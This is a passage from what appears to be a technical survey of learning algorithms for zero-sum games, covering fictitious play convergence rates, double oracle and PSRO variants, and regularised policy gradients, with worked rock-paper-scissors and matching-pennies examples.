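In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose both players start with rock and break ties the same way, so that they always make the same move. Each move's score is the total it would have earned against the opponent's moves so far, and exploitability after t rounds is the highest score divided by t. Playing a move leaves its own score unchanged, adds 1 to the score of the move that beats it, and subtracts 1 from the score of the move it beats. After rock, paper, paper, the scores are −2 for rock and 1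 each for paper and scissors, so exploitability is 1/3 and the players face a tie.

If the players switch to the new best response, scissors, its score stays at 1 while rock's rises from −2. After three rounds of scissors, rock and scissors tie at 1 and paper is at −2, which is the same position with the names changed. The players continue in runs of three, so the highest score stays at 1 and exploitability after t rounds is exactly 1/t.

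Now suppose that they stay with paper at the tie. In round 4 the score of scissors rises to 2 and exploitability jumps to 2/4 = 1/2. Rock stands at −3. The players choose scissors until rock has caught up at 2, which takes five rounds, and then once more because they stay at ties, which lifts rock to 3. In general, if a run ends with a highest score of h, the old move has h − 1. The three scores always sum to zero, so the remaining move has 1 − 2h, and it needs 3h rounds to climb to h + 1. After the opening rock, the runs therefore last 3, 6, 9, 12 rounds and so on. After m of them,

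t = 1 + 3m(m + 1)/2, and the highest score is m + 1.

For large m, t is about 3m²/2, so m is about √(2t/3), and exploitability is about m/t = √(2/(3t)).

| Round | Moves so far if switching (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability | Moves so far if staying | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 2, 0) | 1/3 | (1, 2, 0) | 1/3 |
| 4 | (1, 2, 1) | 1/4 | (1, 3, 0) | 1/2 |
| 9 | (4, 2, 3) | 1/9 | (1, 3, 5) | 2/9 |
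| 10 | (4, 3, 3) | 1/10 | (1, 3, 6) | 3/10 |
| 10,000 | | 0.0001 | | 0.0082 |

Both columns are correct runs of fictitious play on the same game, yet after 10,000 rounds one policy is 82 times as exploitable as the other. When players keep their current action at ties, exploitability also sometimes rises, so it is no longer a progress measure in discrete play, although it still converges to zero by Robinson's theorem.

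A programmer may choose the slow version without noticing, because many maximum functions return the first of several tied entries, which amounts to a fixed order of preference. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out the moves for the order rock, paper, scissors. The players keep their current move at two of every three ties, the runs last 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on, and exploitability falls at about 2/(3√t). In this game, exploitability falls at a rate of order 1/√t or faster under any tie-breaking rule. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, prove this for a family of games that generalises rock-paper-scissors to more moves and unequal stakes, provided that both players start alike.

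### How slow it can be

Robinson's proof guarantees only a very slow rate of convergence across all zero-sum games. If the players have m and n moves, the gap after t rounds is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)). With ten moves each, the exponent is −1/18, so halving the gap could take 2^18, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in all games, so halving the gap would take only four times as many rounds. This was plausible because many no-regret methods achieve that rate and the continuous version of fictitious play converges even faster.

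Daskalakis and Pan refuted the version of the conjecture that lets players break ties however they like. In their game, both players name a number from 1 to n, and player 1 wins 1 if the numbers match. Player 1 therefore names the number that player 2 has named most often, and player 2 names the number that player 1 has named least often. When n = 2, breaking every tie to make the gap as large as possible gives a rate of t^(−1/2).

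The three-number game contains the slow two-number game. The construction starts at a point where player 1 has named all three numbers equally often and player 2 has named 3 the most. Player 1 keeps naming 3, while player 2 names 1 and 2 until its own counts are equal. All three numbers then tie for player 1, and 1 and 2 tie for player 2. Both can stick to 1 and 2 and play the slow two-number game from the beginning until player 1's counts are equal again. The gap that builds up during this play adds to the gap of the larger game. When the procedure repeats, the gap shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/3), and the same construction with n numbers gives t^(−1/n).

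This slow convergence requires an adversary who breaks ties in a way that changes over time. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in 2021 that fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) on the same game if each player breaks ties by a fixed order. The conjecture remained open for non-adversarial tie-breaking until Wang constructed a 10-by-10 game in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3), with no ties after the first round.

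Wang's game joins three copies of rock-paper-scissors and adds a tenth move, which both players make once, at the start, to set the opening scores. The players spend a long phase inside one copy, then move to the next. The payoffs between copies make each copy restart its slow spiral from an early stage. Phase k lasts about k² rounds and raises the highest score by about k. After K phases, t is of order K³ and the highest score is of order K², so the gap is of order 1/K, or t^(−1/3). In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, if players keep their current move at ties, run k lasts about k rounds and raises the highest score by 1, so the same arithmetic gives t^(−1/2).

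Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) generalized this in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*. For every integer k ≥ 2, they build a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again with a unique best response in every round after the first. With 76 moves the rate is t^(−1/8), so halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. Therefore, no single exponent holds for all zero-sum games, even without ties. The proof is recent and they developed it with the help of language models, but they also checked the construction in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They leave open how slow the process can be for a given number of moves, and which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate.

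These games are all built to be hard. Daskalakis and Pan's preliminary simulations on games with random payoffs suggested convergence at Karlin's rate. The worst cases matter mainly because nobody can say in advance how many rounds an unfamiliar game will need.

Fictitious play can also take a long time to reach an equilibrium move, but this is less harmful than it sounds because exploitability can be low in the meantime. *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2010) proves that the number of rounds before anybody plays an equilibrium move can be exponential in the length of the game's description. For example, in a symmetric zero-sum game with moves A, B and C, suppose B beats A for 1 point and C beats both A and B for one millionth of a point. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose C. If both start with A, the best response is B, which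 would have scored 1 point in total against the moves so far. That total stays at 1 as the players repeat B, while C's total grows by a millionth of a point per round, so they choose B for about a million rounds before they try C. During those rounds the average policy is as far from equilibrium as possible, since it gives C no probability, but its exploitability after t rounds is only 1/t.

### Using the gap to choose the step

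Fictitious play fixes the size of each step in advance. Markakis and Santorinaios instead choose each step size to minimize exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors with both players at rock, the best response is paper. If both move a fraction η of the way to paper, then against the new strategy paper scores 1 − η and scissors scores 2η − 1. Exploitability is the larger of these two scores, and it is smallest at η = 2/3, where it equals 1/3.

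At that point paper and scissors tie. If the players break the tie by choosing paper, any step towards it makes things worse, so the best step is zero and the method gets stuck. Markakis and Santorinaios noticed that their program escaped anyway, because rounding errors produced steps of a few billionths that broke the tie. They then changed the method to require a small minimum step. They prove that the new method's gap falls as 1/T after T rounds, as in continuous time, with a constant that depends on the game. In their experiments on random games, it was faster than ordinary fictitious play.

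The drawback is that somebody must calculate the gap and pick one step size for both players. With a payoff matrix, this takes little compute. If each best response is itself a reinforcement learning problem, every candidate step size would require solving new problems.

### Shapley's game

Robinson's theorem is about zero-sum games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley gave a general-sum game with three moves per player in which fictitious play never converges. With the moves renamed, each player picks 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 earns 1 if the numbers match, and player 2 earns 1 if its number is one higher than player 1's, with 1 following 3. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose uniformly at random, and each earns 1/3 on average.

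Suppose both players start with 1 and keep their current move at ties. Player 2 soon switches to 2, and they play (1, 2) until 2 is player 2's most frequent number. Player 1 then switches to 2, giving (2, 2), player 2 moves on to 3, giving (2, 3), and play continues through (3, 3) and (3, 1) back to (1, 1). The runs last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44 and 66 rounds, and each is eventually about 1.47 times as long as the one before. In rock-paper-scissors the runs also grow, but so slowly that each becomes a negligible part of the history. In Shapley's game each run makes up about a third of all rounds played by the time it ends, so the averages keep moving around the cycle.

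The continuous-time argument shows exactly what goes wrong. Let G be the sum of what the two players' best responses earn against the averages. The earlier calculation, now with a separate payoff for each player, gives

dG/ds = (sum of the two payoffs when the best responses meet) − G.

In a zero-sum game, the term in brackets is 0, G equals W, and the gap decays. In Shapley's game, one of the players wins at every stage of the cycle, so the term is 1 and G tends to 1. G would be 2/3 at the equilibrium, so the averages cannot approach the equilibrium. Exploitability at the end of each run settles near 0.14.

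Shapley's game is not an isolated case. According to Krishna and Sjöström (1998), in *On the convergence of fictitious play*, the process cannot in general converge in cycles to a mixed equilibrium where both players use more than two moves, unless the game is zero-sum. The cancellation still occurs in some zero-sum games with more players. Ewerhart and Valkanova (2016), in *Fictitious Play in Networks*, study players who each play two-person games with their neighbours, and prove that continuous-time play converges at the rate 1/T whenever the payoffs of the whole network sum to zero. Each neighbour contributes a separate term to a player's payoff, and the terms cancel as before. The paper also shows that this convergence does not hold in general for zero-sum games with more than two players.

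### Fictitious play with neural networks

In a game like poker, a player can't simply count moves. Because the average plays a single past policy for the whole game, each policy should influence it in a given situation only to the extent that the policy gets there. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games*, give the rule. If α is the weight of the new best response, r its probability of reaching the situation through its own choices, and R the same probability for the old average, then the new average in that situation is

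(1 − λ) × old average + λ × best response, where λ = αr / ((1 − α)R + αr).

For example, the tenth best response added to the average has α = 1/10. If it reaches a situation with probability 0.9 and the old average reaches it with probability 0.1, then λ = 1/2, so the new policy contributes half of the behaviour in that situation despite making up only a tenth of the mixture.

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver published two methods on this basis in 2015. One calculates the best response and the average exactly, in time and memory proportional to the size of the game. The other, fictitious self-play, learns both from sampled games. It uses reinforcement learning to approximate the best response and supervised learning, which trains a program to reproduce given examples, to find the average. Leslie and Collins had shown in 2006 that a version of fictitious play keeps similar guarantees with approximate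 best responses, provided their errors vanish over time.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced neural fictitious self-play, which gives each player two networks. The best-response network estimates the value of each action. Its loss is the squared difference between that estimate and a target, which is the reward received plus the network's own estimate of the best value available next. The average network is a classifier trained to predict the actions the player chose while following the best-response network, and its loss is the negative log-probability of those actions. Its training examples contain each situation about as often as past best responses reached it, so the weights λ need no separate calculation.

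The players mostly follow their average networks, so each best-response network trains against something close to the opponent's average policy. In a small fraction of games, a player follows its best-response network instead, and these games supply new examples for the average network. The memory of examples must represent all of training. If it kept only recent examples, the average network would learn a recent average, and the method would no longer approximate fictitious play.

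In Leduc poker the method approached a Nash equilibrium, while ordinary reinforcement learning methods diverged. In limit Texas hold'em it played nearly as well as the strongest programs of the time, which relied on expert knowledge of poker. The hold'em result came from match play, which is weak evidence about exploitability. The method has since become a standard baseline, and a later section covers Rudolph and colleagues' comparison of it with simpler gradient methods.

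Neither network's loss includes exploitability, and both losses can be low when exploitability is high. For example, if the best-response network has converged to mediocre replies, the average network can imitate them perfectly. An idealised version of the process converges to equilibrium, and researchers check the actual process by calculating exploitability in games small enough to allow it.

Chen and colleagues apply fictitious play to a fixed set of recorded games, with no simulator. They reweight the data so that the recorded opponent appears to play the current average policy, and train a best response on the result. In one demonstration, the data came from rock-paper-scissors players who chose rock 60% of the time and each other move 20%. Imitating the data gave a policy with exploitability 0.4, because paper beats it. Ordinary reinforcement learning learned to play paper every time,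 which has exploitability 1. Fictitious play on the reweighted data approached the equilibrium.

When the data omit some situations, the equilibrium of the true game may be impossible to find. Chen and colleagues tested this in rock-paper-scissors by adding a second kind of rock that has the same payoffs as the first but appears in the data only when it wins. A plain learner predicts that this rock always wins and chooses it every time, which makes its policy as exploitable as possible. They therefore used a best-response learner that penalises actions with little support in the data, which reduced exploitability to a low level. They describe NashConv as a surrogate loss for such cases, but they do not train any network by differentiating it. The best-response learner instead minimises its error in predicting rewards, plus the penalty.

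## Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play replies to the plain average of the opponent's past moves, so a bad early move keeps some weight for a long time. Double oracle instead calculates the weights by solving a small game in which the players may use only the policies found so far. It then searches the full game for a policy that beats the solution. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced the method for planning against an opponent. Its running example is a robot choosing a path while an adversary places sensors that penalize some routes. A table with a row for every possible path would be enormous, but once the sensors are in place, finding the best path is an ordinary planning problem with fast algorithms. The two "oracles" are the algorithms that find a best response for each player.

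### How double oracle works

The method starts with one deterministic policy per player and repeats four steps:

1. Fill in the payoff table of the meta-game, with a row for each of player 1's stored policies and a column for each of player 2's.
2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game, which gives each player a meta-strategy.
3. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's meta-strategy among all the policies of the full game.
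4. If neither best response earns more than that player's meta-strategy already does, stop. Otherwise, add the best responses to the populations.

Step 2 is easy in a zero-sum game because linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, solves it in time polynomial in the size of the table. The difficulty lies in step 3 and the number of rounds.

If the method stops, no policy in the full game improves on either meta-strategy, so the meta-strategies are a Nash equilibrium of that game. If it doesn't stop, at least one best response earns strictly more than the player's meta-strategy. No stored policy can do that, because the meta-strategies are an equilibrium among the stored policies, so this best response must be new. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so the method must eventually stop.

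In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the method takes three rounds:

| Round | Each player's population | Meta-equilibrium | Exploitability | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | 1 | paper |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper | 1 | scissors |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | 0 | none better |

In round 2, paper beats rock and nothing in the meta-game beats paper, so both players choose paper and are as exploitable as before. Exploitability falls only when the method adds the last move. It has to add every move because the only equilibrium uses all three.

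Double oracle saves work if a large game has an equilibrium that mixes only a few policies. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that in many games the number of policies needed shrinks, depending on how long the game lasts and how much hidden information is revealed during play.

### Policy-space response oracles

In a game like poker, the best responses in step 3 are too expensive to compute exactly. In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which learn them by reinforcement learning:

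```
start with one random policy per player
estimate the payoff table
set every meta-strategy to uniform
repeat:
    for each player:
        repeat for many games:
            draw an opponent policy from the opponent's meta-strategy
            play a game against it
            improve the player's new policy by reinforcement learning
        add the new policy to the player's population
    simulate games to fill in the new cells of the payoff table
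    compute new meta-strategies from the table
```

The opponent's meta-strategy stays fixed during each round, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the reply. With K policies per player, the payoff table has K² cells in a two-player game and Kⁿ with n players. Lanctot and colleagues describe a parallel version that fixes the number of rounds in advance and trains the policies for all of them at once, each against slightly outdated copies of the others. This version avoids storing the table but follows PSRO less accurately.

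The last line of the loop does not specify how to compute the meta-strategy. Different rules for computing it turn PSRO into methods from earlier sections. In the table, best responses are exact and the starting strategy is rock.

| Weight on the stored policies | Resulting method | Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors with 1, 2 and 3 stored policies |
|---|---|---|
| all on the newest | iterated best response | 1, 1, 1 |
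| equal | fictitious play | 1, 1/2, 1/3 |
| equilibrium of the meta-game | double oracle | 1, 1, 0 |

Iterated best response is the cycling learner from the first section. By the third round its population contains all three moves, but it uses only scissors. Fictitious play adds paper twice in a row and stores both copies. Another rule puts all the weight on the opponent's policy that is still in training, which gives plain self-play between two learners training at the same time.

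Lanctot and colleagues were not satisfied with any of these rules. Fictitious play ignores the payoffs when it sets the weights, so it can concentrate weight on the better policies only by producing the same best responses repeatedly. Double oracle often gives a stored policy no weight, so the next learner gets no practice against it. Their compromise guarantees every policy a minimum probability. One of their solvers, projected replicator dynamics, raises the weight of policies that do better than the current mixture, lowers the weight of those that do worse, and then adjusts the weights if any fall below the minimum. A later section covers Balduzzi and colleagues' rectified Nash response, another rule for choosing opponents, and versions of PSRO for more than two players, which use correlated equilibria to deal with partners that overfit to each other.

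### Three quantities in the loop

In PSRO, the learner's loss comes from its return against the opponent's current meta-strategy. Reinforcement learning raises this return, and a high return means that the learner has found a good reply to that meta-strategy.

Exploitability inside the meta-game is the average amount the players could gain by switching to another stored policy. With the equilibrium rule, it is zero in every round apart from errors in the estimated payoffs, even in the first round, when each population contains a single random policy.

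PSRO is meant to reduce exploitability in the full game, where the players may switch to any policy. If the best responses are exact, this exploitability equals the average of the two learners' final returns, because those returns are the two terms in the formula from the first section. The learners therefore increase the same quantity that the outer loop is meant to reduce.

Exact double oracle computes exploitability as a by-product this way, and step 4 checks whether it has reached zero. PSRO's loop does not compute exploitability, because the learned replies are imperfect and their returns give only a lower bound. The rule for the meta-strategy does not use even this bound, since it uses only the payoff table. A low return is also weak evidence of low exploitability, as in Timbers and colleagues' chess experiments, so a stalled run of PSRO can look like a finished one.

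### Why exploitability can rise

Exploitability did not rise in rock-paper-scissors, but it does in a three-move game from *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Move 2 beats move 1 for 1 point, move 3 beats move 2 for 2 points, and moves 1 and 3 draw. Both players start with move 1.

| Round | Stored moves | Double oracle plays | Exploitability | Least exploitable mixture of stored moves | Its exploitability |
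|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | move 1 | 1 | move 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | move 2 | 2 | move 1 with probability 2/3, move 2 with 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | move 3 | 0 | move 3 | 0 |

(McAleer and colleagues add the two players' gains, so their figures are twice as large.) In round 2, the players drop move 1 because it loses to move 2. Move 1 would still be useful against move 3, with which it draws, but move 3 is not yet in the meta-game. If move 3 beat move 2 for M points instead of 2, exploitability would jump from 1 to M, so there is no limit to how much it can rise in a single round. McAleer and colleagues also ran double oracle on a longer game of this kind, and its exploitability rose in every round except the last.

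Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the stored policies can achieve. It never rises, because every mixture available in one round is still available in the next. In the three-move game, it goes from 1 to 2/3 to 0. The meta-equilibrium need not be the mixture that achieves this minimum.

With exact best responses and unlimited time, the rise in exploitability would not matter, because double oracle eventually reaches equilibrium. In large games, however, researchers stop long before that, and the final mixture may be more exploitable than the initial policy.

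### Anytime double oracle

Anytime double oracle, also from McAleer and colleagues in 2022, uses the least exploitable mixture in every round. For each player it sets up a separate restricted game, in which that player must mix stored policies while the opponent may play anything. The solution for player 1 is the mixture that guarantees the most:

max over mixtures p1 of player 1's stored policies, of min over all p2, of J(p1, p2).

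The method then finds a best response to each player's mixture and adds it to the other player's population. The maximum can't fall when the population grows, because all the old mixtures are still allowed. Neither player's guarantee gets worse, so exploitability never rises and can be used to measure progress.

Anytime double oracle adds the requirement that ties between best responses go to a move not yet in the population, if there is one. In round 2 of the three-move game, moves 2 and 3 both earn 2/3 against the least exploitable mixture. If the method chose move 2, which is already in the population, it would be stuck at exploitability 2/3. The same problem occurs in round 2 of rock-paper-scissors, where paper and scissors both earn 1/3.

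If there are no new best responses to add to the population, the algorithm has reached an equilibrium. In each restricted game, one player is limited to the population and the opponent is not. The opponent's strategy in the solution is a mixture of best responses, so if the population already contains all of them, limiting the opponent to the population doesn't change the game's value. Both restricted games then have the same value as the meta-game, in which both players are limited to the population. The payoff player 1 can guarantee therefore equals the payoff to which player 2 can limit any opponent, and exploitability, which is half the difference between the two, is zero.

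Solving a restricted game exactly is infeasible if the opponent has too many policies. McAleer and colleagues instead let a no-regret algorithm adjust the mixture in many small steps, while the opponent plays a best response to the mixture at each step. No fixed policy could have done better than a best response in any step, so the opponent's regret is at most zero. The exploitability of the average mixture in the restricted game is therefore at most half the mixture's average regret, by the equation from the first section, and this regret tends to zero. Exploitability in the full game can rise slightly between rounds, but by no more than the error left in these calculations.

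Anytime PSRO replaces the exact best responses with one network that trains throughout the round. The algorithm alternates between training the network against the current mixture for a few reinforcement learning steps and updating the mixture against the network. One such update, multiplicative weights, multiplies the weight of each stored policy by an exponential of its reward. The method needs no more games than PSRO, but the network is never an exact best response, so the guarantee no longer applies.

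In 2022 McAleer and colleagues compared these methods with the originals. On random games with 500 moves per player, the anytime version of double oracle was far less exploitable than the ordinary one. In Leduc poker with exact best responses, it was less exploitable early on, but the two ended up equal. With neural networks in Leduc, anytime PSRO did about as well as PSRO and had a much smoother exploitability curve.

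The difference was largest in a hill-climbing game with continuous moves, where PSRO needed about 5 million games to become as hard to exploit as its random starting policies. Anytime PSRO rarely became more exploitable during training and was less exploitable than PSRO throughout. The exploitability values for this game are lower bounds because they were estimated by training new opponents. The paper also notes that in Leduc, both methods finished far more exploitable than regret-based methods.

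A simpler fix is to keep the least exploitable meta-equilibrium found so far, which requires measuring exploitability after every round. In the three-move game, this would have kept move 1 in round 2 and given exploitabilities of 1, 1 and 0 in successive rounds. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024) tested this baseline in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* and found it slightly worse than anytime PSRO.

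### Adding randomised policies

A method that never gets worse can still improve slowly. Suppose an odd number of moves form a circle, and each move beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and draws with the rest. Against any mixture, a move's expected payoff is the probability of the move it beats minus the probability of the move that beats it. These payoffs add up to zero, and none can be positive if the mixture is an equilibrium, so at equilibrium they are all zero. Moves two places apart therefore have equal probability, and in an odd circle this makes all the probabilities equal. A method that adds one deterministic policy at a time has to add every move to reach the equilibrium. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) claims this for a circle of six, but in an even circle every second move is enough, since mixing those equally is also an equilibrium.

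A randomised policy could do the job in one round. The ideal addition would be an equilibrium policy of the full game, but finding one is the original problem, so Self-Play PSRO adds a rough approximation. It runs anytime PSRO and also trains a new policy to beat the opponent's best-response network, which itself trains against a mixture that includes the new policy. At the end of the round, the algorithm adds both the best response and the time-average of the new policy to the population. The average is usually randomised even though each snapshot is close to deterministic. The new policy learns from games that the best-response network plays anyway, so it needs more computation but no more games.

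McAleer and colleagues (2024) found that Self-Play PSRO reduced exploitability much faster than PSRO and anytime PSRO, starting in the first round. This held in Leduc poker, Liar's Dice, small versions of Battleship, and rock-paper-scissors repeated four times. After five rounds of Self-Play PSRO on the repeated game, most of the weight was on the time-averaged policies, which suggests that they caused the improvement. A version that used the ordinary meta-equilibrium instead of the anytime mixture still beat PSRO, but its exploitability rose sharply in some phases.

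Two things weaken this comparison. McAleer and colleagues chose the round length in the table-based experiments to minimise Self-Play PSRO's exploitability in Leduc, then used the same settings for anytime PSRO, so the baseline may not have been at its best. Self-Play PSRO's advantage also comes mostly early in training. It tends to level off at a higher exploitability than anytime PSRO, because a mixture is harder to adjust when one of its components keeps changing. One could switch to anytime PSRO later in training, but McAleer and colleagues have no principled rule for when. In large games, training ends early anyway, so the early advantage may matter most.

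### How many rounds double oracle can need

Double oracle needs at most as many rounds as the game has deterministic policies, but in a sequential game that number is enormous. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that the algorithm can take exponentially many rounds.

In their main example, both players choose a number from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1. The larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the largest number. If both players start with 0, the best response is 1, which wins 2 points, while any larger number wins only 1. Both players then choose 1 in the meta-game. The best response to 1 is 2, and so on up to the largest number. Exploitability stays at 2, the most anyone can win, until the final round.

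The players enter their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. A referee only has to track how the numbers compare so far, so the number of states grows in proportion to the number of digits, k, while the number of double oracle rounds grows like 2ᵏ. With 30 digits and random starting numbers, double oracle takes more than 300 million rounds on average. The equilibrium is a single deterministic policy for each player, so the delay does not come from having to mix many policies.

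No ties occur in this example, so double oracle's tie-breaking rule doesn't affect the result. The other examples apply to more restricted kinds of games, and most need stronger assumptions. "Worst case" in the table means that an adversary makes the choice to prolong the process. In a game tree, only one sequence of moves leads to each position, as in poker.

| Game | Policies each player needs at equilibrium | Starting policies | Ties between meta-equilibria | Ties between best responses |
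|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the other's k-digit number | about 2ᵏ | any | any | any |
| Larger number, bonus for winning by one | 1 | random | none | none |
| Larger number, no bonus | 1 | random | none | worst case |
| General-sum number game, as a game tree | 1 | worst case | worst case | any |
| One of k small contests at random, as a game tree | 2 | worst case | worst case | worst case |

The guessing game matters least, although it sounds the most general. Double oracle takes exponentially long to reach its exact equilibrium, but the most a player can gain by deviating falls to 1/t after 2t rounds, which is a reasonable rate.

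In the last game, the adversary slows double oracle through its choice among tied policies. Chance picks one of k contests, and both players choose 0 or 1. In the first contest, player 2 wins if the choices differ. In each of the others, player 2 wins only if player 1 chose 0 and player 2 chose 1. If player 1 always plays 1, player 2's choices matter only in the first contest, so half of its 2ᵏ policies are tied as best responses. The adversary adds these one at a time, although none of them improves player 2's payoff, so double oracle takes at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ rounds. Adding only policies that improve the payoff would prevent this, but it would not help in the other four games.

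Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether double oracle can be exponentially slow on a zero-sum game tree when no adversary breaks the ties. Poker is a game tree, so this case matters for much of the literature. They also point out that some variants provably need only polynomially many rounds on game trees. Instead of picking one stored policy for the whole game, extensive-form double oracle, for example, lets players choose between stored policies at each decision.

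According to Zhang and Sandholm, tens or hundreds of rounds are enough in practice for strong play, even in games far too large to enumerate. McAleer and colleagues mention two examples: a PSRO variant for the board game Barrage Stratego, and AlphaStar, a StarCraft program whose training somewhat resembles PSRO. However, a strong program can still be highly exploitable, as the KataGo attacks showed.

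### Choosing additions by exploitability

The number game is bad for double oracle in particular, but any rule that chooses the meta-strategy using only the payoffs among stored policies has a similar problem in some game. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that for any such rule and any N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N moves in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every move first, even with exact best responses.

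The proof builds the game while PSRO runs. Whenever the rule produces a mixture that the existing moves do not exploit enough, the proof adds a new move that is the best response to it, was not a best response to any earlier mixture, and beats every existing move. The last move beats all the others, so playing it is an equilibrium, but PSRO doesn't find it until the end. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a rule with access to the full game could reach the same equilibrium in three rounds. Such a rule would be useless in practice, but it shows that the game itself is not hard.

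Global PSRO uses information from outside the meta-game to decide which policies to add. In each round's exploration phase, the algorithm forms several mixtures of stored policies and trains a reply to each. One mixture comes from an ordinary rule, such as the meta-equilibrium, and the others are random. In the selection phase, the algorithm estimates the population exploitability after adding each reply and keeps the reply with the lowest estimate. It also adds the best response that it trained while making this estimate.

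Training a separate network for every candidate would take a lot of computation, so Global PSRO uses one network for all the replies, with the mixture as an additional input, and another for all the estimates. The estimates come from the same procedure as anytime PSRO, in which the mixture and a best-response network adjust to each other. Because the estimates contain errors, a useless policy can look good by chance, so the selection rule penalises candidates that receive little weight in the estimated least exploitable mixture.

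Full-game exploitability is thus the selection criterion for each new policy here, unlike in PSRO. It is still not the loss, and the networks that find the replies train on their returns, as before.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm still converges with the selection, provided that the best responses are exact and the ordinary rule converges by itself. For one family of their hard games, they also bound the expected number of rounds. If the equilibrium mixes S policies and the algorithm tries very many mixtures, the bound approaches 2 + 2S additions, or four for a single-policy equilibrium. With fewer mixtures, the bound depends on the probability that a missing equilibrium policy is a best response to a random mixture. This probability varies by game and could be tiny.

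They tested the method on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for a series of prizes. The largest test was Goofspiel with 13 cards. The table gives the estimated population exploitability, averaged over four runs, after different amounts of training.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
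| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with the meta-equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal weights (fictitious play) | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL with AlphaRank weights | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |

NeuPL with AlphaRank, another rule for weighting the policies, finished best of the 13 methods compared with Global PSRO. It was ahead of Global PSRO at the smallest budget but finished with nearly three times the exploitability. Both methods share one network between policies, which in NeuPL holds the whole population, so the sharing alone does not explain Global PSRO's advantage. Most of that advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues selected among the candidates at random or trained only the reply to the ordinary meta-strategy. In Kuhn poker, Global PSRO did no better than PSRO with the meta-equilibrium, presumably because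 a few policies cover such a small game.

The estimates are noisy. Global PSRO's estimated population exploitability rose from 0.056 after 76.8 million steps to 0.084 after 96 million. True population exploitability cannot rise as policies are added, so the increase of about 0.03 must be measurement error. The gap of almost 0.09 to the best competitor is larger than that increase, but an exact figure for Goofspiel would be useful.

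Population exploitability also scores each method on the least exploitable mixture of its stored policies, which may not be the mixture the method would actually play. Anytime PSRO and PSRO with the meta-equilibrium finish almost level in the table, but this measure leaves out part of anytime PSRO's advantage, which is that it finds that mixture. Ordinary PSRO plays the meta-equilibrium, which can be much more exploitable.

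Apart from 13-card Goofspiel, all these test games are small, and the baselines are mostly other versions of PSRO. In Rudolph and colleagues' comparison on larger games, which the next section describes, PSRO did poorly against much simpler gradient methods. Zhang and colleagues restrict their method to two-player zero-sum games because in other games population exploitability is no longer the solution of a max-min problem and is harder to compute.

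## Regularised policy gradients in self-play

Fictitious play and PSRO need a new best response in every round, and learning each one is a separate reinforcement learning problem. Policy gradient methods avoid this. The players play each other, estimate which actions did better than expected, and shift their policies slightly towards those actions. In zero-sum games this usually fails to converge unless the loss includes a regularisation term that keeps the policies from moving too far towards a single action.

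### Why plain gradient play cycles

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins 1 if the coins match, and the other wins 1 if they differ. Let y be the matcher's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let x be the same quantity for the other player. The matcher's expected winnings are f = xy, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0. If each player takes gradient steps of size 0.1, then

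new x = x − 0.1y, new y = y + 0.1x.

Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², by exactly 1.01, and so multiplies the distance by about 1.005. When the matcher favours heads, the other player drifts towards tails, the matcher follows, and the two spiral outwards. They take about 460 steps to go from a distance of 0.1 to 1, where one of them may be showing the same side every time. Smaller steps slow the spiral, and in continuous time the players move in a circle forever.

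The same thing happens in more complicated games. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) study a family of learning rules called follow the regularised leader. Each player adds up what every action would have earned so far and plays a smoothed best response to the totals. They prove that in zero-sum games with hidden information, if the equilibrium gives every action some probability, the players' strategies keep returning close to where they started.

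A penalty on large values of x and y changes the outcome. With f = xy + (x² − y²)/4, the updates become

new x = 0.95x − 0.1y, new y = 0.95y + 0.1x.

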